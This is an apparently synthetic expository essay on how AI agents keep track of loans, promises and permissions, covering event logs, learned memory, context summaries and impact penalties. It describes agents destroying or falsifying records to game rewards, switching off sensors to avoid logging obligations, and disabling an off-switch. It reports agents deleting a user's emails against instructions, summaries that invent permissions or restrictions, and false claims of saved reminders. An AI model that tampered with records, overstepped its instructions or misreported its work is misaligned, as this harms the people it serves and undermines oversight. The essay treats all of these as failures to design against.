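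A grant should initiate a permission only if the person giving it had the right to do so, which the robot can derive from the same log. For example, a rule can require HoldsAt(owns(neighbour, garden), Monday 9:00), which follows from the purchase of the house and the absence of any later sale. The log may also need to record both when each event happened and when the robot learned of it. If the neighbour sends his withdrawal at noon and the robot reads it at 15:00, a visit to the garden at 14:00 was without consent, but the robot had no way of knowing this. A household reviewing the log would blame the robot unfairly if it saw only the first time, and would wrongly conclude that the neighbour had agreed to the visit if it saw only the second.

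All these derivations treat an event that is not in the log as one that did not happen. The result of a gap in the log depends on which event is missing:

| Missing event | What the robot concludes | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | Nobody owes anything | It sells a borrowed ladder |
| Release | The household still owes the ladder | It keeps a ladder it could have sold |
| Grant of consent | It may not enter | It stays out unnecessarily |
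| Withdrawal of consent | It may still enter | It trespasses |

A designer who can't make the log complete should therefore put most effort into detecting loans and withdrawals. The robot can also check with the neighbour before it relies on an old permission.

### Two models with promises written in

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) includes commitments in an agent's world model. The paper's robot tries to increase people's power, which is roughly the number of different goals they can reach, without guessing which goals they have. The model's state includes what the robot has committed to, so situations with different commitment histories are different states even if everything else is the same. Commitments also limit the robot's available actions. If it has promised not to sell a ladder, it cannot choose to sell it.

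In one of their examples, a person wants the robot to do either task A or task B, and can press one of two buttons. The robot can do a task at once, commit to doing A for button 1 and B for button 2, or wait for a button without explaining what either does. The robot adds up V^ζ over the two goals, where V is the probability that the person reaches the goal. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable outcomes, and power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum. With ζ = 2, the results are:

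| Robot's choice | Chance of getting A if wanted | Chance of getting B if wanted | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do A at once | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Commit, and the person always presses the right button | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Commit, and the person presses the right button 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.7 bits |
| React to the buttons without explaining them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 bit |

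The last row follows from the assumption that people prepare for the worst action the robot has not ruled out. Without a commitment, either button might lead to the wrong task, so the person may as well choose at random. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not because it is realistic. In this example, the robot gives the person more power by committing than by doing a task at once if the person presses the right button more than about 71% of the time.

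Because the commitment removes every other action, the robot cannot break it. This suits a robot that controls its own future choices, but not the household's promise to the neighbour, which the household can break and must then make amends for. An agent that manages such promises needs the "violated" state from the life cycle and a rule for what to do after a violation.

Burgess (2026), in *Quantitative Promise Theory*, takes a promise to be an agent's declaration of what it intends to do, and adds promises to a probability model. A *sample space* is the set of possible outcomes to which the model gives probabilities. If the outcomes are "returned by Friday" and "not returned by Friday", Burgess pairs each of them with "promised" and "not promised", which gives four. As an invented example, take 100 people who borrow ladders:

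| | Returned by Friday | Not returned by Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to return it by Friday | 54 | 6 |
| Made no promise about the day | 20 | 20 |

A promise raises the chance that a borrowed ladder comes back by Friday from 50% to 90%. If all we know is that the ladder did not come back by Friday, then by Bayes' theorem the chance that its borrower had promised falls from 60% to 6/26, or about 23%. Each further promise that may or may not have been made doubles the number of outcomes.

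For Burgess, a promise is neither a guarantee nor an obligation, and each agent judges for itself whether a promise was kept. His model therefore helps an agent predict what people will do, but not work out what they owe. If a borrower returns ladders on time half the time, whether or not he promises to, then his promises don't help an agent predict when he will be on time. He still breaks a promise each time he says he will return a ladder on Friday and returns it on Sunday.

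### Destroying the evidence

The main danger of explicit records is that an agent may be rewarded for the state of the record. Suppose that the household owes the neighbour money and its robot earns 10 if the ledger shows no debt. Repaying him carries a penalty of 5 for the money and the trip, while deleting the entry carries a penalty of 1 for the effort.

| Action | Total if the ledger counts | Total if the debt counts |
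|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Repay and record the payment | 5 | 5 |
| Delete the entry | 9 | −1 |

Under the first scoring rule, the best action is to delete the ledger entry or, if the ledger is a paper IOU, to burn it.

A designer could add a penalty for being caught. Deleting then earns 9 − pL, where p is the chance that someone notices and L is the penalty. This is worse than repaying only if pL is more than 4. With a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty must be above 40. Even then, the robot would have reason to delete debts to forgetful people, for whom p is close to zero. Keeping the record out of the robot's reach helps more, for example by giving the neighbour a copy or using a log that programs can add to but not delete from.

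Even if the log is protected from tampering, an agent could still keep events out of it or add false ones. A robot could switch off its microphone when the neighbour comes to the fence, so that its labelling function never detects "lend". It could also write a false release into an append-only log. In the event calculus, the false release would end the derived debt just as a real one would.

### The recorded owner and the rightful owner

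An agent may come to care about records even if nobody intended it to. In the discussion of Ege Erdil's question *how path dependent are human values*, one commenter uses house ownership as an example. Under John Locke's and Nozick's theories of property, the rightful owner depends on the whole history of the house, but in practice people look up the owner in a present record. An AI system that learns about ownership from examples may therefore learn that the owner is whoever the records list. This rule needs no history and may fit all the training data, so training may settle on it if it is also simpler for the system to represent than the historical rule. The commenter warns that a system asked to optimise something involving property could then take bizarre actions. For example, it could alter the land register to give someone a house.

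This is a conjecture, but a small calculation illustrates it. Suppose that "rightful owner" takes 20 more bits to encode than "recorded owner", and that a learner halves a rule's initial odds for each extra bit, so it starts with odds of about a million to one in favour of the record. A million ordinary houses, where both rules name the same person, leave those odds unchanged. Suppose the learner then sees houses where the rules differ, with labels that are right nine times in ten. Each label that matches the history and not the record shifts the odds by a factor of nine, so seven of them are enough to overturn the initial preference. Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, but examples where the rules differ would still be useful.

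Suitable training cases include forged deeds, clerical errors, and gifts that nobody registered. The labels have to come from someone who investigated what happened, because labels taken from the register would train the system to rely on it even more.

Even careful investigations can't exclude a third rule, that the owner is whoever the surviving evidence favours. People can label a forged deed correctly only if some evidence reveals the forgery, so this rule agrees with the history in every case they label correctly. A designer needs a simulation to distinguish this rule from one based on the history itself. The program that runs a simulated village has a complete list of every sale and theft, so it can destroy all the evidence of a theft inside the village and still label the victim as the owner. It is an open question whether a system trained on such cases would apply the lesson to real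 houses.

### Rewards for inferred events

Bill Hibbard proposed an alternative in a 2012 paper on model-based utility functions. The agent uses its observations to infer a model of its environment, including parts it cannot see, and then computes its utility from that model. Tom Everitt and others used a related idea in a 2021 paper on *reward tampering*, in which an agent gets reward by interfering with the process that assigns it. They distinguish changing the reward function, such as rewriting a reward machine so that selling a borrowed ladder earns 5, from corrupting the information the function receives, such as by burning the IOU. One of their remedies for the second problem is to base rewards on the agent's beliefs about the state instead of its raw observations.

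Suppose that a robot finds an IOU and becomes 99% sure that the loan took place. Under this approach, it gains nothing by burning the paper. It predicts that the IOU would be gone because of its own action, which is no evidence against the loan. It therefore evaluates the plan while still 99% sure that the household owes the money.

However, some ways of scoring debts give the robot a reason to avoid evidence. Suppose it counts a debt only if the probability is above one half, and it currently puts the probability of a loan at 40%. It counts no debt now. If it reads a letter from the neighbour that would show whether the loan was made, there is a 40% chance that it will have to count one, so it does better to leave the letter unopened. Counting each possible debt in proportion to its probability removes this incentive. The robot then counts 0.4 of a debt if it doesn't read the letter, and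 either 0 or 1 if it does, which averages 0.4.

It is harder to define a loan in terms of a model the agent has learned for itself. Hibbard acknowledged that a designer has to write specifications in advance and match them to structures in the learned model. If that model represents only IOUs and ledger entries, because these were enough to predict the agent's observations, the specification for "loan" may match the records rather than the loan itself.

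An agent may also bring about a real event by bad means. A robot could pester the neighbour every evening until he says they can keep the ladder. He did say it, so a log of this release would be accurate. A rule that accepts any such words as a release would end the obligation to return the ladder. A better rule would also consider how the robot got him to say them.

### When the record makes the fact

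One might object that the record and the fact are sometimes the same thing. Under the Land Registration Act 2002 in England and Wales, registering someone as the owner of land makes them its legal owner, even if the deed behind the entry was invalid. An AI system that learned to treat the recorded owner of registered land as its legal owner would seem to have learned the right rule.

Registration changes which events establish ownership. In the event calculus, a designer would write that registering a buyer, rather than signing a deed, initiates ownership. But registration is still a dated event, and what people may do about an entry depends on how it came about. The law allows the registrar or a court to correct mistakes in the register, and it compensates some people who lose by them. A victim of forgery may therefore have a claim that a genuine seller lacks, even though the register shows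 the same new owner in both cases. The land would also still have an owner if the register burned down, because a fire isn't one of the events that end ownership.

Cash fits the objection better, because a banknote can be spent only while it exists. If the robot burns the neighbour's 50-euro note, he is 50 euros poorer. But the household then owes him 50 euros because of what its robot did, whether or not anyone writes the new debt down.

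## What learned memory keeps and loses

With explicit records, a designer must decide in advance which events to log. An agent can instead learn what to remember. The designer gives it a fixed-size memory that is updated at every step, and training adjusts how the updates work. The designer then doesn't have to list every kind of promise and permission, but what the agent remembers depends on its training data and on what the training measures.

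### A memory updated at every step

The usual tool is a recurrent neural network, like the one in the doughnut shop experiment. It holds its memory as a list of numbers, mₜ, and updates the list at each step:

mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here oₜ is the latest observation, aₜ₋₁ is the agent's previous action, and f is a function the network learns. The memory stays the same size however long the agent runs.

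A recurrent world model adds a second learned function, which takes mₜ and a possible action and predicts the next observation and reward. Training compares each prediction with what happened in recorded episodes and adjusts both functions slightly to reduce the error. Nobody specifies what the memory should contain. If the neighbour's words on Monday help to predict his knock on Friday, a version of f that keeps some trace of those words through the week will make smaller errors, so training will favour it.

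Long gaps make this difficult. Suppose one number in the memory records the loan, and the network multiplies it by 0.9 at every hourly step. After the 96 steps from Monday morning to Friday morning, 0.004% of its value remains. The correction from Friday's error passes back through the same 96 multiplications to reach Monday's update, so it shrinks by the same factor. If the multiplier were 0.99, 38% would remain. Designs such as the LSTM ("long short-term memory") therefore let the network learn when to keep a number almost unchanged.

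### Only the continuations seen in training count

The exact test for equivalent histories covers every possible continuation. Training applies a weaker test that covers only the continuations in the training episodes.

Suppose that the neighbour lends the ladder in half of the episodes and gives it away in the other half, and that the shed looks the same from then on. On Friday, he knocks with probability 0.9 if he lent the ladder and 0.1 if he gave it away. A model that retains this difference can predict 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly, while a model that has merged the two cases can do no better than 0.5. A common measure of error is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome. By this measure, the merged model's error is 1 bit every Friday and the other model's averages 0.47 bits. Retaining the difference therefore reduces the error by an average of 0.53 bits in each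 episode that reaches Friday.

| Training episodes that reach Friday | Average saving per episode from remembering the loan |
|---|---|
| All | 0.53 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 0.005 bits |
| None | 0 bits |

If every training episode stops on Thursday night, the robot's memory can treat "lent" and "given" as the same state without doing worse in training. Training it to predict rewards may not separate them either. Suppose selling a ladder on Wednesday earns 5 at once, and a penalty of 10 follows on Friday if the neighbour comes for a ladder that is gone. In training, every sale earns 5 and the penalty never arrives, so the robot learns to sell all the ladders and gets the highest possible score. In a real household, it receives a penalty on the first Friday that it had no way to foresee, and its memory may no longer show which of the ladders it sold were loans.

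A network with limited memory can also leave out one fact to store another that improves its predictions more. Suppose it has room for one more fact, and remembering Monday's weather saves 0.01 bits on each of the next 60 hourly predictions. The total saving is 0.6 bits, which is more than remembering the loan would save even if every episode reached Friday, so the network does better to store the weather. The measure of error doesn't include how much getting the ladder back matters to the neighbour.

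A network that could merge the two cases at no loss may still keep them apart, because training does not push it to erase the difference and it may have learned from other episodes that "until Friday" matters. A designer can't rely on this, so it is safer to continue some episodes past the deadline, or to assign the penalty on Wednesday, when the robot makes the sale.

### Memory trained for reward

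A world model's memory has to support predictions of everything the agent observes, including much that has no bearing on its task. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, treat prediction as a detour and train the memory directly to earn reward. Their agent keeps an *agent state*, Sₜ, from a finite set, and follows two rules:

Sₜ ~ ν(· | Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ)

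Aₜ ~ φ(· | Sₜ)

The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from". The rule ν gives the probability of each new memory state given the old memory state, the last action and the latest observation. The rule φ gives the probability of each action given only the memory state.

In one example, the agent is a chatbot. The user's message is the observation, the reply is the action, and the user's satisfaction is the reward. If the user writes "yes", the chatbot can interpret this only if it remembers what it asked. Its agent state might hold what the user wants, the people and things the user has mentioned, and how far the conversation has got.

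The learning algorithm, ASMPG, treats the move to a new memory state as another action. After an episode, it adds up the rewards from each step onwards. If the sum is positive, it makes the memory state and the action at that step more likely in the same circumstances, and if negative, less likely.

We can apply this to the ladder with two memory states, A and B. Let *p* be the probability that the robot enters A after a loan, and *q* the probability that it enters A after a gift. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that it sells the ladder in A and in B. If gifts and loans are equally common, and a sale earns 5 for a gift and −5 for a loan, the expected reward is

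2.5 × (*q* − *p*) × (*a* − *b*)

The maximum is 2.5, which the robot reaches if, for example, gifts always lead to A, loans always lead to B, and it sells only in A. But if the robot starts with *p* = *q* and *a* = *b*, a small change to any one of the four numbers leaves the expected reward at zero, because the robot gains only if it both remembers the loan and acts on that memory. Random variation between episodes will usually move the robot away from this point, though this may take a while.

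Kar and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the slope of the expected reward shrinks towards zero as training goes on. Learning therefore settles down, but not necessarily on the best memory, since the slope is also zero at the useless starting point described above. They leave open when such methods find the best policy.

Kar and colleagues tested ASMPG on five simulated tasks. In two mazes, different positions can look the same to the agent. In a third task, the agent balances a pole on a cart but sees only how fast they are moving. The other two involve a machine whose hidden wear depends on past use and repairs, and patients whose response to treatment depends on the toxicity and resistance built up by earlier doses. They ran each method ten times for a million steps. ASMPG had the highest median score on all five tasks, ahead of two versions of a method that learns its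 memory through prediction, but its results fluctuated more during training in the mazes.

In all five tasks, the hidden facts also affect what the agent observes later, so training a memory for prediction also favours keeping them. A loan that the neighbour has forgotten does not affect later observations, so a memory trained only to predict them can drop it. A memory trained for reward will keep it if the people who assign the rewards know about the loan and penalise the sale.

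A memory trained for reward may hold only what one task needs. A robot that learned only when to sell ladders may store borrowed and stolen ladders as the same, since it should sell neither, but it must treat them differently when someone wants to use one.

### Which rewards teach an agent to remember

What an agent is rewarded for also affects how well it learns to remember. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, compared five kinds of memory network and one network without memory on a grid with an invisible path. An agent that steps off the path goes back to the start. The path stays the same until the episode ends, so an agent that remembers where it went wrong can get further each time.

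The researchers kept the grid and the networks fixed and changed the rewards. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over ten runs:

| Network | Reward at the goal only | Reward for progress along the path | Small reward for revisiting known squares | Small penalty for leaving the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
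| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Rewards for progress helped every network with memory, because an agent can earn them reliably only if it remembers the path. They did not help the network without memory, so they did more than make the task easier. Rewards for revisiting known squares came just as often but made the results worse.

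The penalty was only 1/128 for each step off the path and did not change the best policy. But the agents learned to stay on squares they knew were safe until time ran out, so they never reached the situations where memory would have helped. A robot that loses points whenever it bothers the neighbour might similarly stop visiting him and never learn which ladders he wants back.

A small bonus for seeing something new in the current episode helped some networks with this problem. With the penalty still in place, it raised RetNet's success rate from 0.00 to 0.55, but the LSTM's only to 0.17. On a different task, in which the agent had to repeat ten dictated symbols backwards, the LSTM succeeded about 90% of the time and RetNet never did, with or without the bonus. A network that learns to remember one kind of history may therefore fail on another.

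Malegaonkar and colleagues point out that a reward machine with a single state can issue the reward for reaching the goal, because it only has to detect the goal. The agent, however, needs to remember the path to get there. A reward machine large enough to score a task may therefore be too small to serve as the agent's memory for carrying it out. The study tested one learning algorithm in small simulated worlds and measured success without examining what the networks' memories contained.

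### When the history is text

In an agent built on a large language model, the history is mostly text, made up of the user's requests, the agent's replies, and the results from tools such as search or email. The model rereads the full history at each step until the text approaches the limit of what the model can read at once. The software around the model then usually *compacts* the text, often by having a model write a summary that replaces the older part. The next summary covers the previous summary and whatever has happened since. This process has the same form as the recurrent update, but it uses words instead of numbers.

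The summary is supposed to let the agent continue its task. While sweeping the floor, the agent can easily leave out an instruction such as "don't sell the ladder before Friday" because it is irrelevant to sweeping. An agent can also record an instruction that nobody gave, or promise something it cannot do. Three studies from 2026 measured these three errors.

### A restriction lost

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether rules survive summarisation. Each test session begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A long stretch of ordinary work follows, and then a request that the agent can fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checks the agent's final action, for instance by looking at the address on the email. There were nine such tasks, and each model attempted each task three times under each condition. The table gives the percentage of sessions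 in which the agent broke the rule, or would have broken it where nobody had stated one:

| Model | No rule given | Rule in full view | After a summary | After a summary, with the rule pinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
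| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Across the seven models overall, the models broke rules less often after a summary than when the rules were never stated. DeepSeek broke them more often after a summary, in 16 of 27 sessions compared with 10 of 27 with no rule. Chen suggests from this that summarising a rule can be worse than never stating it, but the difference could easily be chance.

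The evidence that missing rules cause the violations is stronger. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was in its context, even when the context was a long history without a summary. When Chen gave it a summary with the rule removed, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and when he put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero. Chen also had models act on each other's summaries. GLM broke the rule in 7% of sessions with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's, while DeepSeek broke it in 93% with its own and 13% with GLM's. GLM's lower violation rate therefore came from the summaries it wrote, not from how it acted on them.

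As the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated summarizing also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

Summaries raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not revealing someone's social security number. Models learn in training to refuse many requests that would break general safety rules, so they don't need a reminder. A loan is like an organisation's rule. A model doesn't learn in training that this household borrowed this ladder, so the agent can't recover that fact if the summary leaves it out.

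Chen's remedy is to *pin* the rule by storing it separately and adding it back word for word after every summary. This took about 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) and brought violations back to zero. Agents completed 99% of permitted requests with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when the rule was in an unsummarised history, so pinning did not make them overcautious. Keeping the oldest part of the conversation, where the rule was, also prevented violations. So did putting the rule in the system message, the operator's standing instructions, which many agent programs never summarise.

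The method can pin only a rule that the software can quote. If the neighbour mentions in the middle of a long chat that he'll need his ladder on Friday, he may not state a rule at all. The rules in Chen's tests also stay in force for the whole session, whereas a loan can end. A pinned sentence that forbids selling the ladder would be out of date as soon as the neighbour said the household could keep it. Pinning a dated log of events would avoid this, because the agent could add what he said to the log and work out whether the ladder may now be sold.

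An incident outside the laboratory may have had the same cause. Summer Yue, Director of Alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it began deleting her emails and that she had to run to her computer to stop it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* more cautiously describes an attempt to delete them. In a post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Yue wrote that the agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. This is her own diagnosis, and a lost instruction wouldn't explain why the agent continued after she sent it several new messages telling it to stop.

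### An instruction invented

*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) looked for sentences about permission that had no basis in what had happened. Agents carried out made-up office tasks, such as merging customer records or publishing a report. For each task, a ledger listed which actions were allowed, which were forbidden and which needed someone's approval. Partway through, the agent wrote a summary, the software deleted the history, and a fresh copy of the model continued from the summary without seeing the user's request.

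A program flagged suspicious summaries, and two AI readers compared the flagged ones with the ledger. On a fresh set of tasks, the readers confirmed these errors:

| Model | Summaries | Invented restriction | Invented permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 13 (1.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 26 (2.4%) | 14 (1.3%) |

The true rates may be higher, because nobody read the summaries the program had not flagged. One of the study's authors also hand-checked 60 items from an earlier set and found errors in 12 that the AI readers had not confirmed.

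Many of the invented permissions came from real events that the agent misreported. In one case, a man named Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and withdrew his approval two steps later, but the agent's summary mentioned only the approval. Omitting a withdrawal can therefore also count as inventing a permission. In other cases, the agent treated a remark by someone with no authority, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval", as permission. These two patterns account for 39 of the 42 invented permissions in the later sets of tasks.

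Chu tested whether such sentences change what agents do by rerunning each task four times from the moment of the summary, with neutral filler in place of the false sentence. For restrictions, he counted the runs in which the agent asked for approval, and for permissions, those in which it acted without authority.

| False sentence | Runs with the sentence | Runs with filler instead |
|---|---|---|
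| Restriction, tasks used to develop the method | 251 of 256 | 151 of 256 |
| Restriction, planned test on new tasks | 126 of 148 | 119 of 148 |
| Restriction, follow-up | 121 of 156 | 106 of 156 |
| Permission, two later sets combined | 24 of 120 | 7 of 120 |
| Permission, final set | 17 of 48 | 11 of 48 |

For restrictions, the large effect on the development tasks did not carry over to the new tasks. The planned test found no significant difference (p = 0.58). The follow-up found one (p = 0.027), but mostly in one model, and a further planned check was not significant (p = 0.11). Most of the false restrictions in the new tasks arose after the system refused the agent's request to act on the wrong document. With the false restriction deleted, the agent still did not know which document was the right one. When Chu replaced the false restriction with the correct permission, requests for approval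 in the planned test fell to 43 of 148.

The effect of false permissions looks clearer, but Chu combined the two sets only after seeing the results, and the whole improvement came from gpt-oss-20b. Agents that had the full history instead of a summary never acted without authority in those two sets.

Chu also found that changing one sentence in the agents' standing instructions prevented most invented restrictions. The original sentence was "Some actions need approval." In a planned test on new tasks, he replaced it with one saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. The share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents still asked for needed approvals about as often as before.

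The new sentence works because the rules in these tasks name every approval an agent needs. Households rarely write all their rules down, so a robot with the same instruction might sell the neighbour's ladder without asking because no rule mentions ladders. The main experiments also used small models on artificial tasks, so they don't show how often larger commercial agents make these errors. According to two OpenAI reports about its own models, which Chu relays, summaries written during training sometimes contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data, and monitors flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's.

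### A promise without the means

When a chatbot says "I'll remind you tomorrow at nine", the user may stop thinking about the task. But many chatbots run only when the user sends a message, so they can't send a reminder on their own. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise of later action an empty commitment if nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry it out. In the life cycle of commitments, the agent has created a commitment that it can never discharge.

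Whether a promise is empty depends on the agent's setup, so a researcher can check it as soon as the agent makes it. Tang and colleagues also count two related failures. An agent may claim to have done something it has not done, such as saving a reminder. It may also promise to act and have the right tool, but not use it.

One study tested four open-weight models, with between 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later delivery, or remembering something for next time. It used five set-ups. With no tools and no information about when they would run, the models failed in 45.9% of replies. With tools that did not help with later action, such as a calculator, they failed in 32.8%. Three additions to those tools, each added separately, lowered the failure rate: a scheduler to 14.8%, a way to pass requests to human staff to 23.7%, and a memory that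 lasts between conversations to 28.8%. In the memory set-up, 10.4% of replies included false claims, typically that the agent had saved a preference it had never written to memory. A user who mentions a shellfish allergy might therefore wrongly assume that the agent will know about it next week.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. They told the model what it could and couldn't do between messages, gave it firm instructions to use the right tool or decline, or had a checking program flag bad replies for the model to rewrite.

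| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Extra refusals of feasible requests with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | |
| State the facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | 1.9 points |
| Give firm instructions | 5.3% | 10.4% | 8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 0.8 points |

Stating the facts helped only when the agent had no way to act later. Rewriting the reply worked best, but it only removes the promise. The user gets an honest reply but still no reminder, even though the agent could have used its scheduler.

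A much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of replies without tools, mostly because it told users that it couldn't do what they asked. It also judged all the replies, including its own, so this figure is less certain than the others. People who checked a sample of the smaller models' replies agreed with about 69% of the failures the automatic checker had flagged. Even if all the disputed cases were false alarms, the smaller models would still have failed in at least 31.5% of replies without tools.

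Each test ended with the agent's reply, so the study can show that an agent was able to keep its promise but not that it later did. Tang and colleagues checked whether the agent had called a suitable tool but not what it had entered, so a reminder to return the ladder would have counted as a success even if it was set for the wrong Friday.

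## Measuring an agent's impact when nothing physical changes

A designer who can't list every promise and debt might hope to cover them with a general instruction to leave the world much as it was. An *impact measure* expresses this instruction as a numerical penalty on how far an agent's actions change the world from a chosen baseline. Researchers developed such penalties to prevent *side effects*, which are changes nobody asked for, such as a robot breaking a vase on the shortest path across a room. The designer doesn't have to mention vases, because breaking one changes the room more than going around it.

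### What an impact measure computes

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate two choices that a designer has to make. At each step, the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state is from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

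The simplest d counts the features that differ between the two states. Another measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. This second measure gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty, so an agent that has to break one vase has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. *Relative reachability* solves that problem by looking at all the states the agent could still get to:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = the average over all states s of max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

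R(x; y) is γᴺ if the agent needs N steps to get from x to y, and 0 if it can't get there.

Suppose the ladder can be in the shed, in the neighbour's garden or sold. In the baseline it is in the shed, and γ is 0.9. In one step, the robot can either carry the ladder between the shed and the garden or sell it from the shed.

| Where the ladder is | Reach "shed" | Reach "garden" | Reach "sold" | Penalty |
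|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shed | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Garden | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| Sold | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |

The values in the table don't depend on whose ladder it is. The penalty for selling is ten times the penalty for returning, which seems sensible for a borrowed ladder. If a sale earns 5, a robot with β = 10 sells no ladders, whether borrowed or not, and a robot with β = 5 sells all of them.

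*Attainable utility* replaces the list of states with a set of other reward functions and measures how much the agent's ability to earn reward under each one changes. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, generated these functions at random and found that five were enough to prevent a side effect in a small grid world. Their method penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that prevents people from switching it off gains ability. In their tests, an agent penalised only for losses disabled its off-switch.

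### Three baselines

The *starting-state* baseline is the state the agent started in. The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since it started. The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

The starting-state and inaction baselines make the penalty a non-Markovian reward, meaning that it depends on history as well as the current state. Two robots may be in the same shed on Thursday, one having started when the ladder was already there and the other when it was still in the neighbour's garden. Under the starting-state baseline, only the second is penalised for the ladder's position. The inaction baseline also requires a model of everything that would have happened since the start if the agent had done nothing. The stepwise baseline goes back only one step,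 so the effects of the agent's earlier actions count as part of the normal state of the world.

Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline rests on an assumption about how the world came to suit people's wishes. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world already suited them when the agent began. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way would make the world suit them. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does.

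### The ladder under each baseline

Suppose the robot starts on Tuesday with the ladder in the shed and takes one step a day. The state records only whether the ladder is in the shed, and the penalty is 1 for each day on which this differs from the baseline. The totals from Wednesday to Friday are:

| What happens | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot sells the household's own ladder on Wednesday | 3 | 3 | 1 |
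| Robot sells the borrowed ladder on Wednesday | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Robot returns the borrowed ladder on Wednesday | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Robot does nothing and the deadline passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbour fetches his ladder on Wednesday | 3 | 0 | 0 |

None of the three baselines distinguishes the two sales, and under each one the robot scores best by keeping the ladder past Friday. The last row shows a further problem with the starting-state baseline, which gives the robot a reason to lock the shed before the neighbour arrives. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In their test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a person who would eat it when it reached the end. Agents that used the starting-state baseline with either relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt.

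The inaction baseline can lead an agent to undo its own good work. In a second test, a vase was about to fall off a belt, and the agent earned a reward for rescuing it. With the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, agents took the vase off, collected the reward, and put it back on the belt to break, because it would have broken if they had done nothing. Similarly, a robot that earned a reward for returning the ladder might return it and then take it out of the neighbour's garden again. The stepwise baseline avoided both problems in these tests, since it penalizes the agent only once for each change.

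But the stepwise baseline has trouble with delayed effects, such as missed deadlines. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A designer can make the agent predict this and receive the penalty when it opens the door. But once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

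Now suppose that the robot itself borrows the ladder on Monday, and that its state includes whether a loan is overdue. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot on Monday for Friday's breach, whether or not it later returns the ladder, and from Tuesday the robot has no reason to return it. The inaction baseline compares Friday with a world in which the robot never borrowed anything, so it gives the robot a reason to return the ladder. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the baseline from the start. But this gives no such reason to a robot that starts on Tuesday, after someone else has borrowed the ladder, even though the household has the same obligation to the neighbour.

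### Adding "owed" to the state

The obvious repair is to add a feature for whether the household owes the ladder. If the penalty counts changed features, this makes matters worse:

| Action | In the shed? | Owed? | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the household's own ladder | yes → no | no → no | 1 |
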